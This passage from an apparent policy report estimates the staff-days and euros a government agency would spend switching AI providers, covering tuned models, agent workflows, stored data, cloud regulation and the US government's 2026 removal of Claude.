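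Published comparisons do not settle whether a newer general model can replace an older tuned one. In an early comparison, the software company Pieces reported that a tuned Claude 3 Haiku outperformed the newer and larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untuned, by 9.9 per cent, but this figure comes from a company blog and the models are now old. Chen and colleagues tested the question more carefully. When they replaced a user's old tuned model with a newer one that had only general training in film tagging, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. After they retrained the newer model on the user's own tags, its accuracy was more than two points higher than the old one's.

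These were small phone models, and the task depended on private taste, which a general model has no access to. Benefit letters are different because the law is public, and the agency can write down its house style and its rules for routing letters to teams, then send them to the model with each letter. Good instructions can improve a model's results considerably. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a smaller model with an optimised prompt scored 91 per cent on a test of closing nested brackets correctly, while a larger model without one scored 72.5. The same prompt raised the larger model's score to 80.

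Tuning probably matters most where the clerks' practice is hard to write down, such as judging when a claimant's angry letter is really an appeal. The agency can measure how much tuning helps by giving its held-out letters to an untuned model with good instructions and comparing the results with the tuned model's. The test is inexpensive, and the agency can run it now, while the tuned model is still available.

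### The benefits agency's bill

All the figures for the agency are invented. It fine-tuned Provider A's model in four rounds of 1,500 new examples each, so it now has 6,000 examples. A staff-day is 7.5 hours and costs €400.

To replace the model, the agency converts the examples to the new provider's format and removes any that reflect old benefit rules. Adapting the instructions and training the new model takes three staff-days and €2,000 of computing, which is equal to the cost of five more staff-days. Two clerks then grade all 900 drafts, each spending five minutes per draft, for a total of 20 staff-days. Experienced caseworkers spend half an hour on each failure, finding the cause and writing the correct reply. The agency expects 180 failures in the first round, 90 in the second and 45 in the third. Each round needs new letters, because a model trained on the corrected replies would score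 misleadingly well on the same letters.

| Task (staff-days, all invented) | Examples kept | Examples lost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing 6,000 examples | 16 | 200 |
| Adapting the instructions | 10 | 10 |
| Training, with computing | 8 | 8 |
| Grading drafts, three rounds | 60 | 60 |
| Reviewing failures | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 115 | 299 |
| Cost | €46,000 | €119,600 |

If the agency kept its examples, grading is the largest item, at just over half the total. Training is the smallest, which fits Xu and colleagues' figure of about four hours for a single adapter on one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres. A budget that covered only the provider's training fee would leave out almost the whole cost. The ten days for the instructions are the least certain entry. If the instructions took the 60 days that Venkataraman and colleagues give for manual work, the total would be 165 days.

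If the agency lost the examples, clerks would have to find or write 6,000 good replies and have colleagues check them, at fifteen minutes per reply. Preparation would then take 200 days, two thirds of the total. In a cutoff, the same clerks would be answering claimants by hand, so the agency would have to choose between answering claimants and rebuilding the model.

Record-keeping also determines how the work of switching grows. Replacing the model after the first tuning round would have taken 103 staff-days with the examples and 149 without them, and after the fourth round, 115 and 299. Each round adds four staff-days if the agency keeps good records and fifty if it doesn't, because without them the only record of the clerks' work is inside a model that the agency cannot take with it.

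An agency that has lost its replies but kept the incoming letters can partly make up for the loss by running the letters through the old tuned model and training the new one on the answers. Chen and colleagues did this for film tags and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the users' real choices. For writing headlines, which is closer to drafting replies, the real examples still did better. The agency would have to check Provider A's terms first and do the work before losing access, since a cutoff also removes the old model.

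If the agency used an untuned model, it would skip the preparation and the training but would still have to grade the drafts and review the failures, which would take 91 staff-days. That is only 24 fewer than the full replacement if the agency kept its examples, but 208 fewer if it lost them. The untuned model is therefore most attractive to an agency with poor records.

Over a few years, the price per letter may matter more than any of these one-off costs. At 20,000 letters a day and 250 working days a year, a replacement that costs one cent more per letter adds €50,000 a year, more than the €46,000 total cost of the move.

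## Pricing the rebuilding of workflows

The benefits agency's letters service includes more than the tuned model. The agency has also built an integrated workflow of software, tools, approvals and staff habits around Provider A's model. Moving to another provider means redoing some of that work, and the amount depends on how deeply the model is built into the agency's own systems.

### From a chat window to an agent

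At first, a clerk copied each letter into a chat window, asked for a reply and pasted the answer into the case file. (The agency and its history are invented.) None of the agency's software relied on Provider A, and another company's chat window could have done the same job. But the clerks had learned which requests produced a usable draft and which benefits the model tended to confuse, and they had saved their best instructions in their accounts.

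Staff can value their skill in writing prompts highly. Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told its employees to stop using Claude, while ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. An anonymous employee of the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, told the news site NOTUS that reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts and that the decision would wipe out 18 months of effort. That was one person's forecast, and some prompt-writing skill carries over to other models.

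Later, the agency's developers connected the case software to the model, so each letter now goes to Provider A automatically and comes back with a category and a draft. The software must follow the provider's request format, which sets the field names, where the instructions go and the error messages. Staff also adjusted the provider's safety settings, because the standard filter blocked letters in which claimants described domestic violence. Managers monitor the system through the provider's dashboard, which counts requests, costs and blocked letters in its own categories.

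This year the agency turned the model into an agent, so it can now choose actions as well as write text. The case software sends it the letter and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. If the claimant has moved, the model returns a request to run the "find claim" tool. The software runs the search and sends back the result. The model then requests "propose change of address", and the exchange continues until the model writes the reply. A clerk approves the change and the reply before either takes effect.

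Developers can convert the format of these tool definitions quickly, but rewording the descriptions takes longer because they revised each one until this particular model picked the right tool. Provider A also stores the agent's conversations. A letter may wait a week for a missing document, and during that time the agency has only a reference number for the conversation. If access ended, clerks would have to start every open letter again. InnovateUS's *How Governments Are Buying AI Now*, the outline of a workshop for public servants, lists agents, memory and workflows that cannot move between providers among the risks of buying AI.

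### Low prices first, higher prices later

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) defines a switching cost as one that arises when a buyer makes an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. This definition helps the agency decide what to count. Rewriting tool descriptions to suit Provider A's model is a switching cost, but teaching clerks benefits law is not, because that knowledge is useful with any provider.

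These costs let a seller charge existing customers more. In an invented example, two sellers can each provide a service for €10 a year, and a customer who has used one of them for a year would lose €6 by switching. In the second year, the current seller can charge up to €16, because its rival would lose money charging less than €10 and switching would cost the customer another €6. Both sellers foresee the extra €6, so they compete for it by cutting the first year's price to €4. The customer pays €20 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

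Klemperer presents this as the simplest case and says that markets do not usually work so well. Sellers with locked-in customers tend to concentrate on them and compete less for their rivals' customers. Buyers who expect prices to rise later respond less to a low price now, so sellers gain less by offering one. The pattern also distorts how much people buy. If a printer is cheap and its ink is expensive, people buy too good a printer and print too little.

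Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them, but the effect depends heavily on what buyers expect. Klemperer acknowledges that real markets had provided little convincing evidence and that the few laboratory experiments suggested higher profits for sellers.

The pattern of a low initial price followed by a high one is clearest when sellers negotiate with each customer and can tell new customers from locked-in ones. Government contracts often meet both conditions. The low price may also benefit one year's budget while the increase falls on a later year's, so the people who pay more may never have received the bargain.

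### One dollar per agency

US federal agencies buy much of their software through the General Services Administration (GSA). In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. That month it also added Claude for $1 and Google's Gemini for $0.47 per agency. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov, the programme behind these deals, and about 3.4 million people could use the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

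The deals mainly covered chat products, although Google's also included cloud services. A purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft listed an API among Claude for Enterprise's possible connections, but Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes the October 2026 agreement as the first to extend the discount to all of its products, including API access. The low prices therefore encouraged the kind of dependence that the benefits agency had when its clerks used a chat window.

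Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, calls this behavioural lock-in. According to FedScoop, she thinks the deals may not tie agencies to a product technically, but she told a George Mason University webinar that most people stay with what they have because moving is such a pain. Shortly before the deals were due to end on 30 September 2026, agencies still had little idea what they would pay next. Carahsoft's Gemini page said customers would have to renew at a per-user price, its ChatGPT page mentioned tiers based on the number of users, and its Claude page gave no terms.

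These are the prices that followed, according to GSA's *Buy SI*, a page named after the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence":

| Provider | First price | Price in late November 2026 | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |

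OpenAI and Anthropic replaced a flat price with a charge for each token, the word fragment by which providers measure use. This raised prices, but less than the theory might suggest. OpenAI also waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user a month (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026), which would come to $180,000 a year for an office of 1,000 people. Neither company requires a minimum purchase. Both offer the same discount to agencies that have never used their models, so they cannot charge locked-in agencies more without putting off new ones. Klemperer's *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995) surveys how the threat of new competitors changes a seller's choice between winning customers and profiting from existing ones. Discounts may shrink if fewer providers compete for government work.

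Costs under the renewed deals are also less predictable than they look. The announcements fix the percentage discount, but none mentions a cap on the list price. Anthropic reports that use across federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year when many of them paid almost nothing. Agencies now pay per token for that larger volume. Analysts quoted in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) warn that per-token costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. OpenAI promises usage estimates and spending controls.

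HHS gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that ten months later the department planned to give Anthropic an interim contract without open competition. HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising. Tillipman said that these were fairly general services and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. But HHS was also preparing a competition and might have wanted to avoid an interruption while it ran. Estimating the cost of switching providers would help show whether HHS was dependent or cautious.

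Tillipman points out that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases, warns against entry prices below cost, and argues that agencies should secure terms and build the capacity to leave before renewal, because they would lose their leverage afterwards. GSA advises buyers to start from their needs, run small pilots, protect data, involve senior officials and monitor costs, but its advice doesn't cover the cost of leaving. In *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) agrees that GSA's draft contract clause for AI addresses real gaps, including weak exit rights and unchecked dependence on vendors, but objects that it combines these protections with sourcing mandates and political conditions.

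### Porting a sample of connections

A procurement office can estimate the cost of leaving a provider by counting the connections between its software and the provider's model, then porting a few of them to another provider. Developers at the benefits agency count 40 connections. Of these, 25 are single requests, such as sorting a letter, and 15 are agent tools or depend on stored conversations.

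They draw four of each kind at random, because if they chose for themselves they would probably start with the ones they understood best. They port all eight to Provider B and record the hours, including time spent on failures:

| Kind of connection (all figures invented) | Hours for each of the four | Average | Number in workflow | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 6 | 25 | 150 |
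| Agent tool or stored conversation | 10, 14, 20, 36 | 20 | 15 | 300 |

The total is 450 hours, or 60 staff-days. The agency also calculates a range of 40 to 92 staff-days by assuming that each of the other 32 connections takes as long as the quickest of its kind in the sample, then as long as the slowest. An unsampled connection could still take longer than any in the sample. But the average may be too high, because the 36 hours included building the agency's own store for open conversations, which other connections could reuse.

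A record of failures is as useful as the hours. One ported tool ran without errors, but the new model asked claimants for documents without first checking whether they were already on file. A test of whether the software runs would have missed this. The agency therefore also budgets for running past letters through the whole workflow. It assumes that each of its 300 clerks needs half a day to learn the new model's typical mistakes, and it takes the other figures from earlier projects. It then works out what leaving would have cost at each stage of the workflow's history:

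| Task (staff-days, all invented) | Chat window | Requests from case software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clerks | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Security approval | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Porting connections | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Safety settings and monitoring | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Testing the whole workflow | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 200 | 275 |
| Cost | €64,000 | €80,000 | €110,000 |

Given the range for porting, leaving the agent would cost between €102,000 and €122,800. The estimate is more sensitive to the assumed training time than to that range. The total would be 165 staff-days if each clerk needed only an hour of training and 425 if each needed a whole day. The agency can check the assumption with a small trial, giving ten clerks the new model's drafts and timing how long they take to reach their usual speed.

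Replacing the tuned model would add €46,000 if the agency has kept its examples, bringing the total to €156,000 before the cost of moving stored data. That is about one cent per letter over a three-year contract at five million letters a year. Provider A could raise its price by roughly that much at renewal before leaving became cheaper than staying. A negotiator who knows this can ask for a price ceiling before signing.

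In a cutoff, three developers would need 13 to 31 working days for the porting alone, but benefit payments start to run late after three days.

### Common formats and coding agents

Many developers would consider these estimates too high. Several providers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular, so a developer can move a simple request by changing little more than an address and a model name. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, lets developers describe a tool once and connect it to models from different companies. AI coding agents can do much of the remaining conversion.

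Common formats make single requests cheaper to move between providers, but they help less with agents, because a tool description in a standard format can still lead a new model to pick the wrong tool. In the tests of moving prompts between models, average losses were small but a few prompts failed completely. Most tools would therefore probably port easily, but staff would have to search for the exceptions. Providers can also add features that the standards do not cover, such as stored memory. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that rivals could not sell blades for them. He advises governments to favour compatibility, and notes that their own purchasing matters more than usual in such markets.

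Evidence that coding agents make it cheap to move workflows between AI providers comes largely from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic reports that a developer in a US state government moved nearly 900 API methods (operations that a program offers to other software) to a new framework in two days instead of the planned month, about ten times faster than expected. But this was one unnamed developer, the plan may have been too generous, and the move was between software frameworks rather than AI providers. In a four-week pilot in Utah, also reported by Anthropic, 71 per cent of 34 developers said they had saved at least 20 hours, or about an eighth of their working time.

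If coding agents made porting ten times faster, the benefits agency's porting work would fall from 60 staff-days to six. Its total would fall by only about a fifth, from 275 staff-days to 221, because the agents do not shorten the clerks' training or the security review. An agency with 40 complicated connections and only five clerks would save far more.

Evidence that switching remains expensive is also thin. The HHS notice and the employee's complaint to NOTUS show reluctance to move, but neither includes a measured cost. FedScoop reports that the Food and Drug Administration began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini in 2026, so at least some government tools can change models. Until agencies publish how many hours such moves take, an agency's best guide is probably a small porting test of its own.

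### When agents write the software

Coding agents can also create a new kind of dependence. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that AI agents are changing how software is produced, which makes control over the means of producing it strategically important. In traditional development, a specification describes a system to people, tests check the finished code, and logs help engineers find faults. When agents plan, write and revise the code, the specification becomes their instructions, and they use test results and logs to decide what to do next. They also create plans and memory, some of which they later overwrite.

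For the benefits agency, this could mean that nobody on its staff fully understands the case software any more. Suppose an AI agent added a rule that holds certain replies for two days to comply with a court ruling, and the only record of the reason is in the agent's memory on the provider's servers. After a cutoff, the agency would still have the code, but a developer might delete the rule, thinking it was a mistake.

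This dependence is probably weaker than dependence on a tuned model, because the agency keeps the code as text that people and other models can read. The agency can reduce the dependence further by storing specifications, tests and the reasons for changes on its own systems, and by keeping enough engineers to judge whether the software is right. Schieferdecker expects human work in software to move towards these tasks, so an agency that cuts its engineers because AI agents write the code would lose the people it would most need to change provider.

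The choice of coding agent also affects the estimate for the letters service. In the invented government, the coding assistant comes from Provider B, so developers could use it to replace Provider A's model. If it came from Provider A, a cutoff would remove both the letters model and the fastest tool for replacing it. The agency should therefore port some of its sampled connections without a coding agent and use those hours to estimate how long recovery from a cutoff would take.

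## Pricing the move of stored data

The €156,000 estimate for leaving Provider A leaves out the cost of moving the agency's records. The agency keeps 50 million pages of letters and case notes, along with scans and phone recordings. These fill 500 terabytes at the cloud company that resells Provider A's model. All of the agency's figures are invented. Rebuilding the controls and software around the files costs much more than copying them, which is fairly cheap.

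### Why services gather around data

In 2010 the software engineer Dave McCrory compared data to a planet. As data builds up mass, he wrote in a post quoted by *An economic model for Data Gravity* (2020), it becomes more likely that "additional Services and Applications will be attracted to this data". He called this tendency data gravity. A passage quoted in Weisinger's *Data Gravity* attributes the pull to latency, the delay before data arrives, and throughput, the amount that can move each second. McCrory later published a formula for data gravity and asked other engineers to help test it, according to InfoQ's *Dave McCrory Unveils Initial Formula for Principle of Data Gravity* (2012).

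Cloud companies charge egress fees for sending data out of their data centres. *An economic model for Data Gravity* compares the cost of keeping a program and its data in one cloud with the cost of splitting them between clouds, and concludes that egress fees are high enough to push both into the same cloud.

The size of the stored files gives an agency little reason to run a letter-answering language model in the same place. If Provider A's model reads 20 pages of the claimant's file with each of the agency's 20,000 daily letters, it reads 400,000 pages a day, or about 800 megabytes of plain text. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second could send that text in under a second, and at an illustrative fee of €0.05 per gigabyte the transfer would cost four cents a day.

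The agency still has good reasons to buy its model from the company that stores its records. That company already has security approval, and its software controls which clerks can open which files. Sending claimants' files to a different company would require another contract and another privacy assessment. So where the records are stored probably affects the choice of model more through paperwork than through network speed.

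### Why search stops working with a new model

Clerks search the agency's archive by meaning. A clerk who types "housing repairs" also finds a letter that says "the roof has leaked since the storm", although the two share no words. An embedding model converts each text into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agency computes an embedding for every page once and stores it. When a clerk searches, the model converts the query too, and the software returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

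Embeddings from one model can't be searched with another. For example, one model might produce only two numbers, the first high for housing and the second high for illness. It would give a letter about a damp flat (0.9, 0.1) and a sick note (0.1, 0.9). Another model might have learned the same topics in the opposite order and turn the query "damp flat" into (0.1, 0.9), which matches the sick note. Real models spread meaning over all their numbers in patterns that arise in training, so embeddings from two models are incompatible even when they have the same length. The software would return the wrong pages without reporting an error.

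If Provider A also supplies the embedding model, a cutoff stops the search immediately. The agency would still have every page and stored embedding, but it could not convert a new query into an embedding.

The remedy is to embed the whole archive again with a new model. At 500 tokens per page, 50 million pages contain 25 billion tokens, which would cost $2,500 to embed at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens. When OpenAI released two embedding models in January 2024, it charged $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens, which would make the bill $500 or $3,250. Prices change, so the agency should use its new provider's current price, but even at ten times the illustrative price, the job would cost only $25,000.

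Speed could matter more than price. If the new provider accepted ten million tokens a minute, the work would take about 42 hours. The agency could avoid the problem by running an open-weight embedding model on its own machines.

### Copying 500 terabytes

The archive holds 500 terabytes, or 4,000 trillion bits at eight bits per byte. Copying it at 10 gigabits a second takes 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days. Few offices can use the full capacity of such a line. At half that speed the copy takes more than nine days, and on a fully used 1-gigabit line it takes about 46 days.

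Benefit payments start to run late after three days, so even the ideal transfer of the whole archive is too slow for an emergency. But clerks can keep payments going with only the files for open cases. If those take up 5 terabytes, the same line can copy them in 67 minutes.

This works only while the agency still has access to its cloud account. If the cloud company closes the account, the agency can recover only what it has already copied elsewhere. At an illustrative storage price of €0.02 per gigabyte a month, a second copy of everything would cost €10,000 a month. A second copy of only the open cases would cost €100 a month and would protect the service that matters most in the first week.

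The egress fee for moving the whole archive once, at the same €0.05 per gigabyte, would be €25,000.

### What costs more than copying

Copying a file does not copy its access rules. The agency has 300 such rules in the old cloud's format, tied to that cloud's user accounts. One rule lets only a small team see the addresses of people fleeing domestic violence. A mistake in rewriting it could put someone in danger, so staff have to rewrite and test every rule. At an hour and a half per rule, this takes 60 staff-days.

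Security classifications can also get lost in the move. Some systems store a label such as "confidential" in the file, while others store it in the cloud company's software. In the second case, a plain copy of the file arrives unlabelled, and staff have to restore the labels and check a sample. If the new cloud is approved only for less sensitive material, some records can't move there.

Logs record who opened which file and when. An auditor or a court may ask for them years later, so the agency has to match the old user accounts to the new ones and export the logs in a form it can still read then.

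Pipelines are programs that move data between systems. Each night, one of the agency's pipelines removes bank details from new letters before they go to the model, and another updates the search index. The agency has 12 pipelines, all written with the old cloud's tools, and expects each to take five staff-days to rebuild.

The agency needs two totals, because it can leave Provider A without leaving the cloud company:

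| Task (staff-days, all invented) | New model, same cloud | New model, new cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding and testing the search index | 15 | 15 |
| Copying files and checking the copies | 0 | 10 |
| Access rules | 0 | 60 |
| Security classification | 0 | 20 |
| Logs | 0 | 15 |
| Pipelines | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 180 |
| Staff cost | €6,000 | €72,000 |
| Cost with embedding fee | €8,500 | €74,500 |

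The table treats one dollar as equal to one euro and leaves out the egress fee. It also assumes that the new cloud company already has security approval. If it doesn't, getting approval could take longer than everything in the table.

With these figures, leaving Provider A costs €164,500 if the agency stays with its cloud company and €230,500 if it moves. The €66,000 difference is the cost of data gravity, and it gives the agency a strong reason to pick its next model from the same cloud's catalogue, even if a better one is available elsewhere. That choice would protect the agency against another withdrawal by Provider A but leave it just as dependent on the cloud company.

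### The UK regulator's findings on cloud switching

The best public evidence on how often customers switch cloud providers comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which concluded in July 2025 that competition in the cloud market was not working well. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch each year. In 2024, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic computing and storage, and Google, the third largest provider, had 5 to 10 per cent. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, but they still spend most of their money with one.

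The CMA found that many customers think the costs of moving outweigh the benefits. It also heard praise for quality and innovation, so a low switching rate could partly reflect satisfaction. It named egress fees as a key commercial barrier, especially for small customers and those with a lot of stored data. The technical barriers it found are similar to the largest items in the benefits agency's table. Cloud companies' features and interfaces differ, staff skills don't transfer easily, and providers give too little information about how to work around these differences.

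Some customers did not call egress fees decisive. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* suggests that other barriers may explain this, even if the fees had affected those customers' behaviour. This makes it hard to say how much switching would increase if only the fees were removed.

The CMA also found that AI features played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected that role to grow. This is consistent with customers choosing a cloud first and then buying AI from it, but doesn't prove that they do. The finding also dates from mid-2025, before much of the growth in government use of AI.

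The investigation recommended that the CMA consider using its strongest digital powers on AWS and Microsoft. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead relied on voluntary steps by the two companies, listed in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. The waiver also covers customers who move only one service. Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost to move data between them. The board said it remained to be seen how far the steps would widen customers' choice.

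When the CMA reviewed progress in October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees for customers who leave and had started to connect their data centres directly to rivals' (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. In November it began asking developers about access management and ease of switching, with answers due on 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

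Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the end of egress fees "benignly unproductive" for competition. The hypothetical agency's figures partly support this view. A waiver would save it a useful €25,000, but it would still spend €48,000 on access rules and pipelines.

### The EU's right to switch

The EU has gone further by making switching a legal right. Since 12 September 2025, its Data Act has let cloud customers move to another provider or to their own machines. They have to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that the Act also binds providers outside the EU that serve customers inside it. Providers may charge only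 the direct costs of a switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date.

These rules help with the archive more than with the AI built on top of it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only companies that sell basic infrastructure have to make sure that exported data works at its destination, while others just have to hand it over. The benefits agency could therefore receive a complete export of its embeddings and still be unable to search them without the model that made them.

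The Act's definition of exportable data covers the customer's inputs and outputs but excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. A provider would probably argue that this exclusion covers the parameters of a fine-tuned model. The agency can claim its letters and the drafts, but it cannot count on receiving the tuned model. The Act also does not require the next provider's model to produce equally good replies.

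The switching rules may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending them in a package to simplify digital law. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes cloud switching as one of the most disputed parts of the package. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would exempt custom-made services bought before 12 September 2025 from most switching duties, but not from the phasing out of charges. Infrastructure services would stay covered. An agency that had a supplier build its AI system before that date could lose much of its protection.

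Greenberg Traurig notes that the amended text would also let providers charge proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. A ban on switching charges helps an agency less if it still owes two years of fees. Procurement staff should add any early termination penalty to the cost of leaving, and check it before they accept a discount for a longer contract.

The current rules are written for a planned exit, in which the provider keeps the service running while the data moves. A provider that has to obey a foreign government's order may not be able to keep it running.

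### Records at home, model abroad

How much of this applies to a real government depends on how much it already keeps with foreign cloud companies. In the UK, that is nearly everything that appears in spending records. In 2023/24, 95 per cent of public bodies bought directly from the largest US cloud companies. Including those that used software running on these companies' platforms, the share rises to 99 per cent of more than 1,100 organisations. Stan (2026), in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*, reports that £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion these organisations spent with major technology suppliers went to the US cloud companies or their resellers.

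A council with one small account counts the same as a department that runs everything in the cloud, so the percentages measure how common the reliance is but are a poor guide to how deep it goes. The spending figure is a better one, though, like other contract totals, it can't be used to tell which services would stop.

Many governments respond to this reliance by requiring that records stay in the country, which can help protect privacy and bring the records under domestic courts. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 still allows American authorities to demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. A ministry can reduce this risk by using a domestic host, or by encrypting the records and holding the keys itself, though a model has to read a letter unencrypted to answer it.

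Where the records are stored has even less effect on whether the model keeps working. When Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June 2026, a customer with all its files in a national data centre lost access to the models along with everyone else. The files and the model are supplied separately, so an order against the provider stops the model wherever the files are. A cloud company's "sovereign" service may keep both data and staff inside the country and still offer a model that someone abroad can withdraw.

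Storing records on an agency's own machines shortens the recovery, because staff can connect a substitute model without first retrieving the data from a closed account. Suppose the benefits agency kept its open cases, their search index and an open-weight embedding model on its own machines. On the morning after Provider A withdrew, clerks could find any current file within seconds, but they would still have to answer 20,000 letters by hand.

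## Checking the estimates against the US government's removal of Claude

The benefits agency's figures are invented, so they need checking against a real case of a government leaving a provider. One such planned exit came in 2026, when the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude.

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, saying that these uses could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could do reliably. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier able to restrict or alter its model was a national security risk.

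According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave heavier users such as the Pentagon six months. According to the same order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which put the deadline at 2 September.

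### What the Pentagon had built on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, later said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

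Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software, summarised large amounts of intelligence, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Its best-known use was inside Maven, Palantir's targeting and analysis system. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven was helping to choose and rank targets in Iran when the ban came, and that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

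Maven also depended on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Two people familiar with the system told Reuters, whose report Air Force Times carried in March, that Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. Developers across the Pentagon also used it to write software. The order therefore removed both a model and one of the main tools for rebuilding the software around it. The benefits agency avoids losing both at once by buying its coding assistant from Provider B.

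The government seems to have had no complete list of these uses. After the ban, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic. The appeals court that later reviewed the ban accepted Hegseth's wish to avoid "the delay, expense, and uncertainty that would result from a granular inquiry" into every contractor's use. Banning all the uses looked faster than listing them, but someone still had to find each use before replacing it.

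### Minutes for the model, months for the rest

Scientific American reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir called the swap simple. Palantir has a commercial reason to make its product look easy to adapt, but the claim is plausible because the software mostly needs a new address and request format. Most of the time needed to replace a model goes to the other steps.

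Re-approval is slow partly because the company, the cloud service and the model each need approval. Anthropic's security clearance, which let it support classified projects, took 18 months of vetting. The cloud service that hosts a model must be authorised for the sensitivity of the data. Each time Anthropic supplied a new version of Claude, cloud companies and the Pentagon also tested its security and evaluated its answers before approving it for operations. A rival that already has a clearance and an authorised cloud service still has to get its model through these tests.

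Forecasts of how long recertification would take varied widely. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Next, developers have to connect the new model to the data and rebuild the workflows. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, according to one of Reuters' sources, and Pentagon developers faced losing the agents they had made to search large datasets. Neither Reuters nor Scientific American forecasts how long this work would take, but later statements allow a rough estimate. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI,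 Google and xAI for its classified systems. On 10 September, Michael said that the Maven work had moved "months ago". If the June tests included Maven, the move probably finished in June or early July, three to four months after the order.

Validating a new model means checking that its answers are good enough for the job. The Pentagon's evaluators give a model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its results with those of other models and people. A planned exit makes this easier, because staff can send the same questions to the old and new models and compare the answers. After a cutoff, they could compare the new model only with answers they had saved from the old one.

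There is no published figure for retraining staff either, but Scientific American expected it to take much longer than the swap. Experienced users learn which of a model's answers need checking. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. A department could therefore have a working substitute and still make more errors for a while, and an estimate in staff-days would not include those errors.

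| Step | Time | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting another model | Minutes | Scientific American |
| Re-approving existing systems | Months | A contractor, in Air Force Times |
| Certifying a new system in place of an old one | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, in Air Force Times |
| Reconnecting data and rebuilding Maven's workflows | Roughly 3 to 4 months | Inferred from Michael's remarks and the June tests |
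| Validating outputs | No figure | |
| Retraining staff | "Much longer" than the swap | Scientific American |

The steps overlap, so adding up these times would exaggerate the total.

### A month past the deadline

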